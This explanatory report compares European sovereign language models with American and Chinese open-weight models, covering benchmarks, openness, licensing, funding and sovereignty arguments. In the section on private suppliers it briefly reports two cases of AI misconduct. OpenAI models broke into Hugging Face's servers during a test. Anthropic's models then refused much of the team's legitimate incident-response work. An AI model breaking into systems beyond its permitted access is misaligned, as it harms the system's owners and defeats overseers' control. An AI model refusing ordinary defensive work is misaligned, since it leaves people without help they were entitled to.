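# European sovereign and multilingual language models and how they compare with US and Asian open-weight models

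## What is being compared

Since about 2022, public consortia, national programmes and one large company, France's Mistral AI, have been building language models in Europe. They want models that handle Europe's languages well, including smaller ones such as Maltese and Irish, and they want to depend less on foreign suppliers. The models include EuroLLM, Apertus, Teuken, Salamandra, TildeOpen and those of Mistral. This report compares these models with those that American and Chinese companies put online for anyone to download, because a European ministry or firm could use one of those instead.

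A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next token is in a text. Tokens are pieces of text, often parts of words, and the number a model needs per word (its fertility) varies by language. The model writes by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. Its predictions depend on parameters, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts to make the predictions better. EuroLLM-22B has about 22.6 billion of them. Models with more parameters tend to be more capable and cost more to run, so a model's score is hard to interpret without knowing its size.

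*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the model's technical report, describes the two stages of training. The developers first trained the model to predict text, using about 4 trillion tokens. This produced a base model, which does little more than continue text and may well respond to a question with more questions. They then trained it on about 10.6 million examples, mostly requests with suitable answers, to produce an instruction-tuned model, the kind people chat with. A fair test compares models of the same kind, because only instruction-tuned models have been trained specifically to answer questions.

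### Closed, open-weight and fully open

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a closed model. Customers send text to OpenAI's service and get text back, but the company keeps the weights (the trained parameters). Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), Moonshot put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face so that others can run the model on their own machines. An open-weight release need not include the training data or the code, while a fully open release includes the weights, data, code and recipe. *Olmo 3* describes a fully open release by Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, which published enough for outsiders to trace the model back to its training data.

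Everyday usage is looser. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that "open source", for AI models, mainly refers to open weights. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reserves the term for releases that also include training code and information about the data. Lambert's Harvard guest lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) treats openness as a spectrum and gives Nvidia's Nemotron as the prime example of an intermediate case, since Nvidia publishes much but not all of the data.

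The distinction affects how fair a comparison is, because a developer that publishes its training data can use only data it is free to publish. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which builds models for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo that this "has consequences on performance and general capabilities". The EuroLLM developers therefore list fully open and open-weight rivals separately. On a general-knowledge test in the EU's official languages, EuroLLM-22B scored 65.6, less than 3 points behind the American OLMo-3.1-32B (68.2), which is also fully open, but more than 14 points behind the Chinese Qwen3-32B (79.9), which is open-weight only.

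Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, which is European and open-weight but not fully open, scored 76.0 on the same test. Being European is evidently not the main handicap, though Mistral differs from a public consortium in funding as well as openness. The comparison with OLMo shows how well the EuroLLM developers did against others who accept the same restrictions, while the comparison with Qwen is more useful to a hospital in Riga choosing a model to download.

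### What "sovereign" can mean

A fully sovereign model is one that a country or region can build, inspect, run and change without a foreign supplier's consent. Many people use the word more narrowly, some to mean only that the model was trained at home and others to mean ownership. In the letter that opens Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, includes the Swiss consortium behind a national model among the groups that could not have rented what they built: "They own it, and that is the whole idea."

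Researchers often want a model they can inspect. Teo says AI Singapore chose Apertus as the basis for one of its models partly because research can require knowing exactly what data a model was trained on and how.

In the least demanding sense, a model is sovereign if its users can run it themselves, so a Chinese open-weight model qualifies. Releasing weights allows other organisations to host and modify a model, as Krywko (2026) points out about an earlier Kimi model in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. A German agency that runs Qwen on its own servers sends no data to Alibaba, and Alibaba cannot switch the model off. But the agency cannot find out everything Alibaba trained the model on, and it could not build the next version.

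Differences in licences complicate the comparison. Lambert notes that Google's terms for the first three generations of its Gemma models let Google restrict their use remotely. Gemma 4 has a standard permissive licence without that clause. The licences for Kimi K3 and Meta's newest open-weight model require companies that sell access to the models to sign a separate agreement once revenue exceeds $20 million. Courts have tested few of these terms.

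Nobody can recall a model that others have already downloaded, but its developer can decline to release the next version. In December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a framework restricting the release of weights for future models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). China's commerce ministry has also proposed that companies get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, think people overreacted to the proposal, since open-source technology would get automatic approval, but they acknowledge that it creates a framework the government could use later.

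### The American and Chinese models

Lambert's timeline of open-weight models begins with Meta's Llama in February 2023. Meta has since changed the name, and announced its newest open weights in October in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The other relevant American families are Google's Gemma, Ai2's fully open OLMo and Nvidia's Nemotron. Ai2's latest addition is a set of five small base models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, presented in *Introducing Olmicro* on 30 November.

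The four Chinese families are Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi, and GLM from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. Qwen comes in many sizes. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported in July that Alibaba had previewed a Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters and promised to release the weights. A Qwen3.8 with 27 billion parameters received more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, dates GLM 5.3's release to 4 September 2026, while Lambert puts it in August.

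| Family | Developer | Newest open weights, late 2026 | Source | Versions the EuroLLM developers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, now Muse | Meta (US) | Muse Spark Open: 816 billion parameters, 42 billion active | Meta | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Gemma | Google (US) | Gemma 4 | Lambert | Gemma 3 12B and 27B |
| OLMo | Ai2 (US) | Olmicro: five models up to 2.7 billion | Ai2 | OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B |
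| Nemotron | Nvidia (US) | Nemotron 3.5 Super: 120 billion, 12 billion active | Brand and Lambert | none |
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.8 | AIAIAI.FYI | Qwen3 14B, 32B and 30B-A3B |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek (China) | V4.1 Flash: 552 billion, 16 billion active | Brand and Lambert | none |
| GLM | Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.3 | Interconnects | none |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI (China) | K3.1 Pro: 2.8 trillion, about 104 billion active | TechNode | none |

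Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many parallel parts and send each token through only a few of them. The "active" parameters are the ones used for a given token. They largely determine how much computing each token takes, while the total determines how much memory the machine needs. Meta fits Muse Spark Open on two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than three times as many parameters as Muse Spark Open. For someone with a single server, the sensible comparison for a 22-billion-parameter European model is a small Qwen or Gemma.

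The versions that the EuroLLM developers tested are also old. Qwen3 dates from April 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by only about four months on average, so a rival from early 2025 is far behind the best open-weight models available today. European models have been updated too (Apertus reached version 1.5 in July 2026), so a published gap applies only to the versions that were tested.

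The Asian models in the published comparisons are almost all Chinese. Qwen is the only Asian family that the EuroLLM developers compare with their own models. Korean models do appear in catalogues. The list that accompanies Kalra (2025) on the European Open Source AI Index website includes LG's EXAONE and Upstage's Solar, but its only entry with "Japanese" in the name is a version of Google's Gemma. Singapore's SEA-LION, a project for Southeast Asian languages, faces much the same problem as the European projects and has dealt with it by adapting other developers' models. Version 4 started from Qwen, according to 王 (2026) in *国产大模型引领全球开源生态*, and another version started from Apertus.

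### How a benchmark score comes about

A benchmark is an exam with an answer key. MMLU, one of the most widely used, has four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. With a base model, testers usually measure the probability it assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, and take the most probable option as its answer. With an instruction-tuned model, they can let it write a reply and look for the option it names. The model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right.

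Random guessing scores 25% on questions with four options, so (*s* − 25) / 75 measures how far a score *s* is from guessing to a perfect score. For a score of 65.6, the result is about 54%. MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, has up to ten options per question, so guessing scores about 10%, and its scores are not directly comparable with MMLU scores.

Chance level matters most on hard tests. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25% on average. With so few questions, luck typically shifts a guesser's result by about 3 points in either direction. EuroLLM-22B scored 26.8% and Apertus-70B scored 21.4%, so neither score is distinguishable from guessing and the gap between them means very little. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 58.6%, far above chance.

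Simple rules that search a written reply for a letter or a number fail when a model formats its answer oddly. The EuroLLM developers instead used language models as judges, giving each one the question, the official answer and the reply, and asking whether the two answers matched. They averaged the verdicts of a Nemotron, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B and a large Qwen3, and found that judges of this kind agreed with human markers far better than rules did. A Qwen judge could favour other Qwen models, but checking a reply against an official answer leaves much less room for favouritism than deciding which of two essays is better.

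Some models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before the answer. This tends to raise scores, especially in mathematics, but makes each answer slower and more expensive. The EuroLLM developers tested every model without it. That suits EuroLLM-22B, because they had removed all reasoning traces from its instruction data, but the results leave out a mode that Qwen3 users can switch on.

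Apart from the translation tests, every multilingual benchmark in the EuroLLM report started as an English one. MGSM, for example, consists of 250 school mathematics problems that people translated into ten languages. Translation makes scores easier to compare across languages because the questions are the same, but it also carries over the American slant of the original and adds any mistakes the translators made. A native benchmark, written from the start in the language it tests, can cover Polish law or Danish idiom, but the Polish and Danish scores then measure different things.

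Contamination is the presence of test questions in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score. Outsiders can look for it in a fully open model. EuroLLM-22B's training data include the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, two mathematics benchmarks on which the developers later tested it. This is not contamination, because the training sets are separate from the test questions, but they contain similar questions from the same source. Alibaba may have done the same with Qwen, or even trained it on test questions, but outsiders cannot check because Alibaba has not published the data.

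Some indirect evidence suggests that public tests overstate open models' performance. *How far behind are open models?* compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that the open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Either leaked questions or legitimate training for well-known tests could explain the difference.

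## Why Europe funds its own language models

The funders of European language models give four main reasons for supporting them, and whether a low benchmark score counts against a model depends on those reasons. They want Europeans to have equally good AI in all their languages, and they want nobody abroad to be able to cut off access to it. They also want models to respect European law and values, and Europe to keep people and companies that know how to train models. The University of Edinburgh, a member of the EuroLLM consortium, gave three of these reasons when it announced EuroLLM-22B in December 2025: gaps in language access, the "uncertain availability" of models from companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba, and the innovation that an open model would allow.

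The reasons for funding European language models rest on different premises, though people often give them together. Some are better arguments for buying text, chips or a good contract than for training a model.

### Equal treatment for 24 languages

The legal starting point is Article 41(4) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which entitles anyone to write to the EU's institutions in any of the 24 languages of the Treaties and receive a reply in the same language. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Equality has a Price* that this right means little if the AI systems that handle this correspondence work much better in some languages than in others. If an EU official uses a model to summarise complaints and draft replies, someone who complains in Maltese may get a worse answer than someone who complains in German.

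This does not justify building a European model, though. The article binds the EU's institutions, and it concerns the answers they give, not the tool used to draft them, so an American model that writes good Maltese would be enough. The case for public money also depends on the premise that companies will neglect small languages because too few customers speak them.

Hakimov and colleagues tested something close to this premise. They calculated each language's economic footprint by adding up the GDP of every country where it is official, weighted by the share of the population that speaks it. They compared these footprints with nine models' scores in dialogue games. The scores run from 0 to 100 and combine how often a model completes a game with how well it plays. All seven open-weight models tended to do better in languages with larger footprints, with rank correlations from 0.22 to 0.78,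 although only the two strongest correlations were statistically significant. The two closed American models showed no such tendency (−0.13 and −0.02). One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 92.0 in Maltese and 91.8 in English.

The market premise is about half right. Smaller markets do seem to get worse open-weight models, but two American companies serve Maltese speakers well without a European subsidy. Hakimov and colleagues conclude that language equality now requires either accepting dependence on closed foreign models or building resources beyond the open web, such as public broadcast archives. Under the first option, the case for funding European models would rest on avoiding dependence rather than on language. The second option is a reason to fund Maltese text at least as much as a Maltese-speaking model, since foreign developers could train on the text too.

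European models do not necessarily handle Maltese well. Mistral Large 3 and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 had the lowest Maltese scores of the nine models tested, at 12.3 and 2.3. But Apertus was by far the smallest model in the test, and the researchers left out EuroLLM, Teuken and Salamandra, which they say would be most relevant to the policy question.

Benchmarks can test this motive more directly than the others, because testers can set equivalent tasks in all 24 languages. They should consider the scores themselves as well as the gaps between languages, because a Maltese speaker would be better off with a model that scores 90 in English and 70 in Maltese than with one that scores 50 in every language.

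### Dependence on foreign suppliers

According to the dependence argument, Europe needs its own alternative to the foreign technology that its governments and firms rely on. The supplier, or the supplier's government, can withdraw that technology, restrict it or charge more for it, and losing it would harm its European users.

The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), dated 3 June, gives the official rationale. The EU depends on outside providers for more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, and the Commission fears that other countries will use this dependence as a weapon. The draft law published with it, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), warns that "unilateral decisions by third-country actors" could disrupt services.

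Nine days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern and covered even the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

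The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the commerce secretary kept the option of reimposing the controls, and that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

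The European Commission saw the US export controls on Anthropic as another illustration that Europe needs more technological sovereignty (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, protested that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026).

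Americans and Europeans both lost access to the models, though some coverage described it as a lockout of Europeans. In *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, Shamir (2026) thinks the administration may have wanted to stop the release for everyone and used export controls to do it. If so, the order was not aimed at Europe, but that makes little difference to a European company that had built its software on Fable.

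The other events that people cite are less clear examples, because neither involved a language model and one began with a European government's action. Shamir, an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, points to the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have given western European countries better access to advanced chips than much of eastern Europe. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before its main provisions applied. The Commission cites Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. The Dutch government intervened in the company in 2025, setting off a dispute that disrupted chip supplies.

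Private suppliers can restrict access without a government order. In March 2026 Anthropic tightened its peak-hour limits for paying users because it was short of computing capacity. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test, the Hugging Face team turned to Anthropic's models for help with the response. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that those models refused much of the work and that the team switched to an open model from China's Z.ai. This is good evidence for keeping weights on one's own machine, but it doesn't show that the weights have to be European.

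Shamir expects a cut-off to do little damage in the short run, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Fable and stayed available, open models were only months behind, and Europe had not yet built American models deeply into public administration. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen warns of serious economic damage if a cut-off comes during a diplomatic conflict and business processes cannot run without strong AI. Both can be right, because the damage from a cut-off grows as Europe uses more AI.

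### Would a downloaded foreign model do?

Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, promotes the company's Large 4 as protection against losing access. Stock told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask above all for "business continuity", and that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". The same is true of Qwen's weights, which removes much of the case for a European model.

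Stock, who sells an alternative to Chinese models, has two replies. The first is that China may restrict exports of its models in future, though this would affect only models that nobody has downloaded yet. The second is that someone could alter a model so that it leaks a company's secrets. This is a reasonable worry. Users can reduce the risk by running the model without internet access, but that rules out many of the tasks people want AI agents for.

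In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen argues for having several European providers, since the firms that publish open weights today may not go on doing so. A new generation of models appears every few months, so a saved copy of Qwen would soon be outdated, even if it still translated letters perfectly well. On this view, a European model is insurance that helps only if foreign developers stop releasing their weights and European developers can by then produce something better than the last foreign model anyone downloaded.

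The Commission's draft law leaves room for foreign model weights. It would grade cloud services by how sovereign they are and require governments to assess which grade each use needs. Its definition of a cloud service includes hosting an AI system but excludes the underlying model. A European company running Qwen in Frankfurt could therefore do well on criteria such as the location of its machines and staff, although control of the software supply chain also counts.

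Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, also quoted by The Decoder, opposes building a rival because he expects Europe to lose any race with American companies at the level of Mythos and Fable. He would have Europe secure access by contract, tie it to investment in data centres and back it with credible trade threats. The EU is already trying part of this. Lucilla Sioli, director of the European AI Office, said the EU's cybersecurity action plan is a blueprint for organising access to the models, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

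Contracts and data centres give the United States more to lose by cutting off Europe's access to American models, but they do not prevent a cut-off, because the models remain under American jurisdiction. The June order covered foreign nationals working inside American laboratories, and a reader replied to Shamir that Washington could still cut Europe off even if Europe hosted every server.

Benchmarks can show how good Europe's fallback would be if it lost access to closed foreign models. For this purpose, the right comparison for a European model is the best foreign model that users could already have on their own machines, not the closed model they lost. How likely a cut-off is and how much Europe should pay to insure against it are political judgements that benchmarks cannot settle.

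### Law and values

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible text for data mining, such as training a model, unless the owner has opted out. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using personal data. Outsiders cannot check whether a developer followed either law without seeing the model's training data. Supporters of European models argue that public bodies need models whose developers follow these rules and publish enough to prove it, and that the big foreign companies do not supply them.

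The Swiss model Apertus comes closest to embodying this argument, although Switzerland is not in the EU. It aims to provide trustworthy, transparent AI that organisations can build on. In *Apertus 1.5*, an announcement by EPFL, one of the universities behind the model, project leader Imanol Schlag says Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents without a commercial provider. That is a good use, but any capable open-weight model running on the canton's own machines would provide the same confidentiality.

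The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including foreign companies, to have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs and to publish a summary of the training data. If regulators enforce this well, Europe could get compliant models without funding its own. Open models are also developed outside Europe, such as the American OLMo. Supporters of European projects can fairly answer that a summary reveals much less than the data itself, and that OLMo's developers concentrate on English.

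The Commission has also proposed amending the GDPR to clarify when developers may train on personal data. If the change passes, a team that left data out because it read the old rules strictly may have accepted a weaker model for little legal benefit.

"Values" are harder to define. The draft Cloud and AI Development Act calls European capacity in frontier AI essential to keeping the AI transition in line with "Union values, safety standards and long-term economic interests", a phrase broad enough to cover almost anything. One concrete worry is political bias. A model that answers every physics question correctly could still repeat the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, and a test such as MMLU would hardly detect it.

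Capability benchmarks do not measure legal compliance. Compliance may even lower a model's scores, because a developer who leaves out a book at its author's request trains the model on slightly less information. Checking compliance requires examining the training data, the licences and how the developer handled opt-outs.

### Skills and industry

The fourth argument assumes that people learn to train large models by training them. If Europe stops, the argument goes, its engineers will leave, its start-ups will build only on other people's models, and nobody will be there to build a European model when Europe needs one. The Commission argues that a few AI infrastructure platforms will grow so large that their advantages in cost and data reinforce themselves, and that catching up will then cost far more. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models,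 chip design and energy-efficient computing.

The worry that people and firms will leave Europe has some basis. Investment funds in the EU raise 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for US funds. The European Commission reports that growing AI and quantum companies are increasingly moving abroad.

In June Geiping told the Science Media Center that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the past two years and that Europe lacked large data centres and the power stations to run them. In October Mistral released Large 4, which has a trillion parameters and ties with China's GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Stock says the company trained it on a 10-megawatt cluster in France, "a fraction of what all the competitors use". Europe evidently still has at least one team that can compete with the best open-weight developers. But that team works for a private company,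 so its success is weak evidence that public consortia produce the same skills.

Another objection is that Europe's problem is using AI, not making it. Only 14% of EU firms used AI in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Europe's Open-Source AI Landscape*, which summarises a report on the subject. Helping firms such as machine-tool makers adopt existing models might do more for the economy than spending the same money on training new ones. The report responds that open tools make adoption easier because they are cheap and reusable, and that Europe can lead in open, multilingual and sector-specific AI instead of competing only to build the largest models. This is a sound reason to support open models, but not necessarily to train them from scratch in Europe, since engineers also learn a lot by adapting foreign ones.

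A good benchmark score is evidence of a team's skill, especially if the team had little computing power, but it doesn't show whether the engineers stayed in Europe afterwards or whether local firms hired them.

### Small budgets, many projects and American chips

Meta will invest $125 billion this year, more than Germany's defence budget, and Shamir notes that its models still do not match those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU has allocated €800 million, less than a hundredth of that amount, to open-source work of all kinds over its current seven-year budget. That money covers projects ranging from internet software to chips, including OpenEuroLLM, an EU-backed project to build open models.

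Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) explains that the headline figures, such as €200 billion for data centres and €100 billion for cloud, AI and very large computing centres, are mostly amounts the Commission hopes to mobilise rather than budgets. The Commission accepts that public funding alone cannot close the gap and hopes to attract private capital.

How much the gap matters depends on why Europe is funding a model. Building a model that writes decent Latvian or publishing clean training data doesn't require $125 billion, and for those goals Schlag's remark about not competing with frontier models is a good answer. It doesn't address what happened in June 2026, when Europe lost some of the most capable models in the world. A 22-billion-parameter model can translate letters during an outage, but it cannot replace Mythos 5 in a search for security flaws. Politicians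 who cite the kill switch on Mythos to justify public funding cannot then excuse a weak model by saying it was never meant to compete with Mythos.

Europe also divides the money it has. EuroLLM, Apertus, Teuken, Salamandra and TildeOpen come from separate teams, and every model trained from scratch has to learn English, code and mathematics again before it can offer anything new. The Commission concedes that its open-source funding has lacked a strategic focus on sustaining projects long term. Its draft law would have public bodies share training data and models to avoid fragmentation, and create "Frontier AI Priority Projects" eligible for special support, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*.

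Hein's call for several European providers conflicts with giving all the money to a single project, which could fail and leave Europe with nothing. Sharing data avoids much of this conflict, since several teams can use the same Latvian corpus at once. But they have to divide up processor time, so the hard choices are about how to allocate it.

The supercomputers that trained EuroLLM, TildeOpen and Apertus use chips designed by Nvidia or AMD, both American companies, so none of these models is fully sovereign. The EU makes only about 10% of the world's semiconductors, and the European Commission calls the EU's dependence on the United States and East Asia for chips, including AI chips, excessive.

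Like downloaded weights, a chip already installed in a Barcelona computing centre keeps working after an export ban, but a ban would make it harder to equip new machines. Each of the AI "gigafactories" that the EU is planning needs computing power equivalent to at least 75,000 advanced AI chips, and the Commission does not expect even pilot production at its proposed European plant for such chips before 2030.

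## The programmes and the models they have released

More than a dozen European teams with public support have released language models since 2022. Some span several countries and try to cover all the EU's official languages, while others work for one country. Mistral, by contrast, is privately funded.

The budgets are hard to compare because much of the support comes as time on public supercomputers. Teams count this time in GPU hours. One GPU hour is an hour's use of one graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train language models. OpenEuroLLM and the initiative behind Apertus each received more than 10 million GPU hours. At an assumed rental price of €2 an hour, 10 million hours would be worth €20 million, about as much as OpenEuroLLM's cash grant from the EU. Leaving out computing time can therefore make a project look half as expensive as it was.

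### Pan-European projects

EuroLLM grew out of UTTER, a project whose members wanted to build assistants for online meetings and customer support. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, funded UTTER. The EU's public record of the project, CORDIS's *Unified Transcription and Translation for Extended Reality*, lists a prototype meeting assistant alongside the three EuroLLM models. EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and its partner countries run shared supercomputers, provided computing time. *EuroLLM-22B* also credits the European Research Council and Portugal's share of the EU's pandemic recovery fund. Because it had several funders, EuroLLM has no single budget to compare with those of the other programmes.

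The EuroLLM project's website lists eight partners: Instituto Superior Técnico and Instituto de Telecomunicações in Portugal, the universities of Edinburgh, Paris-Saclay, Sorbonne and Amsterdam, and two companies, Unbabel and Naver Labs. Both companies now have owners outside Europe. Naver Labs belongs to South Korea's Naver, and the American translation company TransPerfect bought Unbabel in 2025.

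The EuroLLM team released models with 1.7 billion parameters in September 2024, 9 billion that December and 22 billion in December 2025. All three cover the 24 official EU languages plus Arabic, Catalan, Chinese, Galician, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Norwegian, Russian, Turkish and Ukrainian. The 22B model was trained on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *EuroLLM* entry, it is licensed under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model.

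The EuroLLM team released a preview of its 22B model, with weaker instruction training, before the final version. Some published comparisons include only the preview, so their EuroLLM scores do not apply to the final version. The team released an improved 9B model alongside the final 22B.

The 22B model is still the team's flagship. According to the University of Edinburgh, EuroHPC has granted the team 2 million GPU hours on Jupiter, a newer machine in Germany, to add speech, images and video from 2026. The website lists a 9B model that can interpret images and a small mixture-of-experts model as coming "soon", though people can already download previews of both.

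OpenEuroLLM is a separate project, despite the similar name. Its consortium started work on 1 February 2025, according to the launch statement from LUMI, a supercomputing centre in Finland. The budget is €37.4 million, and AIwire (2025) reports that €20.6 million of it comes from Digital Europe, an EU programme for digital technology. The EU also gave the project a STEP Seal, a quality mark intended to help it attract more funding.

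Jan Hajič, a computational linguist at Charles University in Prague, coordinates OpenEuroLLM's 20 partners. Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory now owned by the American chipmaker AMD, co-leads the project, according to Heise's *OpenEuroLLM aims to make AI in EU more independent and diverse*. The partner list on the project's website includes the German company Aleph Alpha, the French company LightOn and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), but not Mistral. An equal split of the budget would give each partner less than €2 million for the whole project.

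Computing time has been a bigger problem than cash. Ten months into the project, EuroHPC granted it more than 10 million GPU hours on four supercomputers, which OpenEuroLLM (2025) describes as the first award of its kind for an AI project. Three months later, in OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), Hajič said the team still had trouble "securing more compute for creating the final models".

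That March update promised an 8-billion-parameter model "by next summer" and a larger one after it. Five days later, AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM takes the next step for European AI sovereignty* (2026) gave autumn as the date for the first models. The consortium released its first official model, Prelude 9B, on 3 December 2026, 22 months after the project began.

Prelude covers 35 languages and has an Apache 2.0 licence. Its developers trained it from scratch on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy. Prelude is only a base model, and OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* warns against using it as a chatbot without further training. The developers promise an instruction-tuned version within weeks. They have published the code, logs and intermediate versions, but are still preparing the data from the last phase of training for release.

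So far, this is of limited use to a ministry that wants a working assistant. But the consortium also spent its first year making resources for other teams, including a large training dataset with permissive licences, a catalogue of training data and a set of small reference models. With EuroLLM, it produced a synthetic dataset for languages that have too little text online. It has not yet released the larger model, which was the main reason it was granted computing time.

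OpenGPT-X was a German project that aimed to serve all of Europe. Germany's economy ministry gave about €14 million to ten partners, led by two institutes of the Fraunhofer research organisation, and work began in January 2022. In November 2024 the partners released Teuken-7B, which they trained from scratch in all 24 official EU languages on the JUWELS supercomputer in Jülich. They released two versions, one under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, and one for research only.

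The German project's funding ended in March 2025. By then, some of its members, including one of the Fraunhofer institutes, the Jülich research centre and Aleph Alpha, had joined OpenEuroLLM, bringing their experience with them.

TildeOpen is a 30-billion-parameter model from a single company, the Latvian language-technology firm Tilde. In 2024 Tilde was one of four winners of the Large AI Grand Challenge, a European Commission competition whose winners shared €1 million and 8 million GPU hours. Tilde used its share of the GPU hours to train the model on LUMI, and released it in September 2025 under CC-BY-4.0, which requires users only to credit the source.

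Tilde's model card, *TildeOpen-30b*, lists 34 languages and prioritises 19 of them because existing models handle them badly. Those 19 have more than 165 million speakers, mostly in the Nordic countries and eastern Europe. The 34 include Icelandic, Albanian and Latgalian (spoken in eastern Latvia) but not Greek, so TildeOpen covers 23 of the EU's 24 official languages. It too is a base model. Tilde says its next step is a specialised translation model rather than a general assistant.

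Another winner, the French company Lingua Custodia (now called Dragon LLM), used the Leonardo and Jupiter supercomputers to develop a new model design that needs less computing power, according to the European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers*.

### Switzerland and Spain

Switzerland has the most productive national programme. Its two federal institutes of technology, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, develop Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, and train it on the centre's Alps machine. The programme began in December 2023 with an initial investment of more than 10 million GPU hours, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*. The ETH Board, which oversees both institutes, then allocated 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028, according to its *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI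 in Switzerland*. That money also supports AI research other than Apertus.

Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecommunications company, also contributes to Apertus and offers the model to its business customers. It has been involved since the first release on 2 September 2025, announced in *Apertus* (EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS, 2025). Apertus 1.0 came in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Its training text included Romansh and Swiss German, which commercial developers have little reason to include.

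Apertus 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. The models now accept images and audio, have an optional reasoning mode and can take in four times as much text at once. Public AI, which hosts Apertus internationally, describes the speech feature as experimental in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The model sizes are unchanged because the developers continued training the existing models, according to the October technical report from EPFL and its partners.

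The licence is still Apache 2.0, but according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, users now have to share their contact details and accept an acceptable use policy to download the new models. The team has also released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 compact models for machines with limited resources (ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS, 2026). Public AI expects Apertus 2 in "months, not years".

Spain's BSC released Salamandra, a family of models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, in October 2024. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez launched the national programme, ALIA, in January 2025 with a larger model, ALIA-40B. BSC trained all three sizes on MareNostrum 5, according to Hugging Face's *ALIA 40b* page, which lists them together.

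Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure* (2025) describes ALIA as entirely publicly funded. El Periódico de Ceuta put the initial investment at €10.1 million. BOE's *Resolución de 27 de marzo de 2026* (2026), a notice in Spain's official gazette, concerns an agreement for the national language technology plan, which the EU's recovery fund finances. The fund's main facility makes its last payments at the end of 2026, so teams that have relied on it will need other funding.

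ALIA-40B was initially a base model. The government released an instruction-tuned version in December 2025, and BSC has updated it since, most recently with a version numbered for June 2026. A separate version can call outside software tools.

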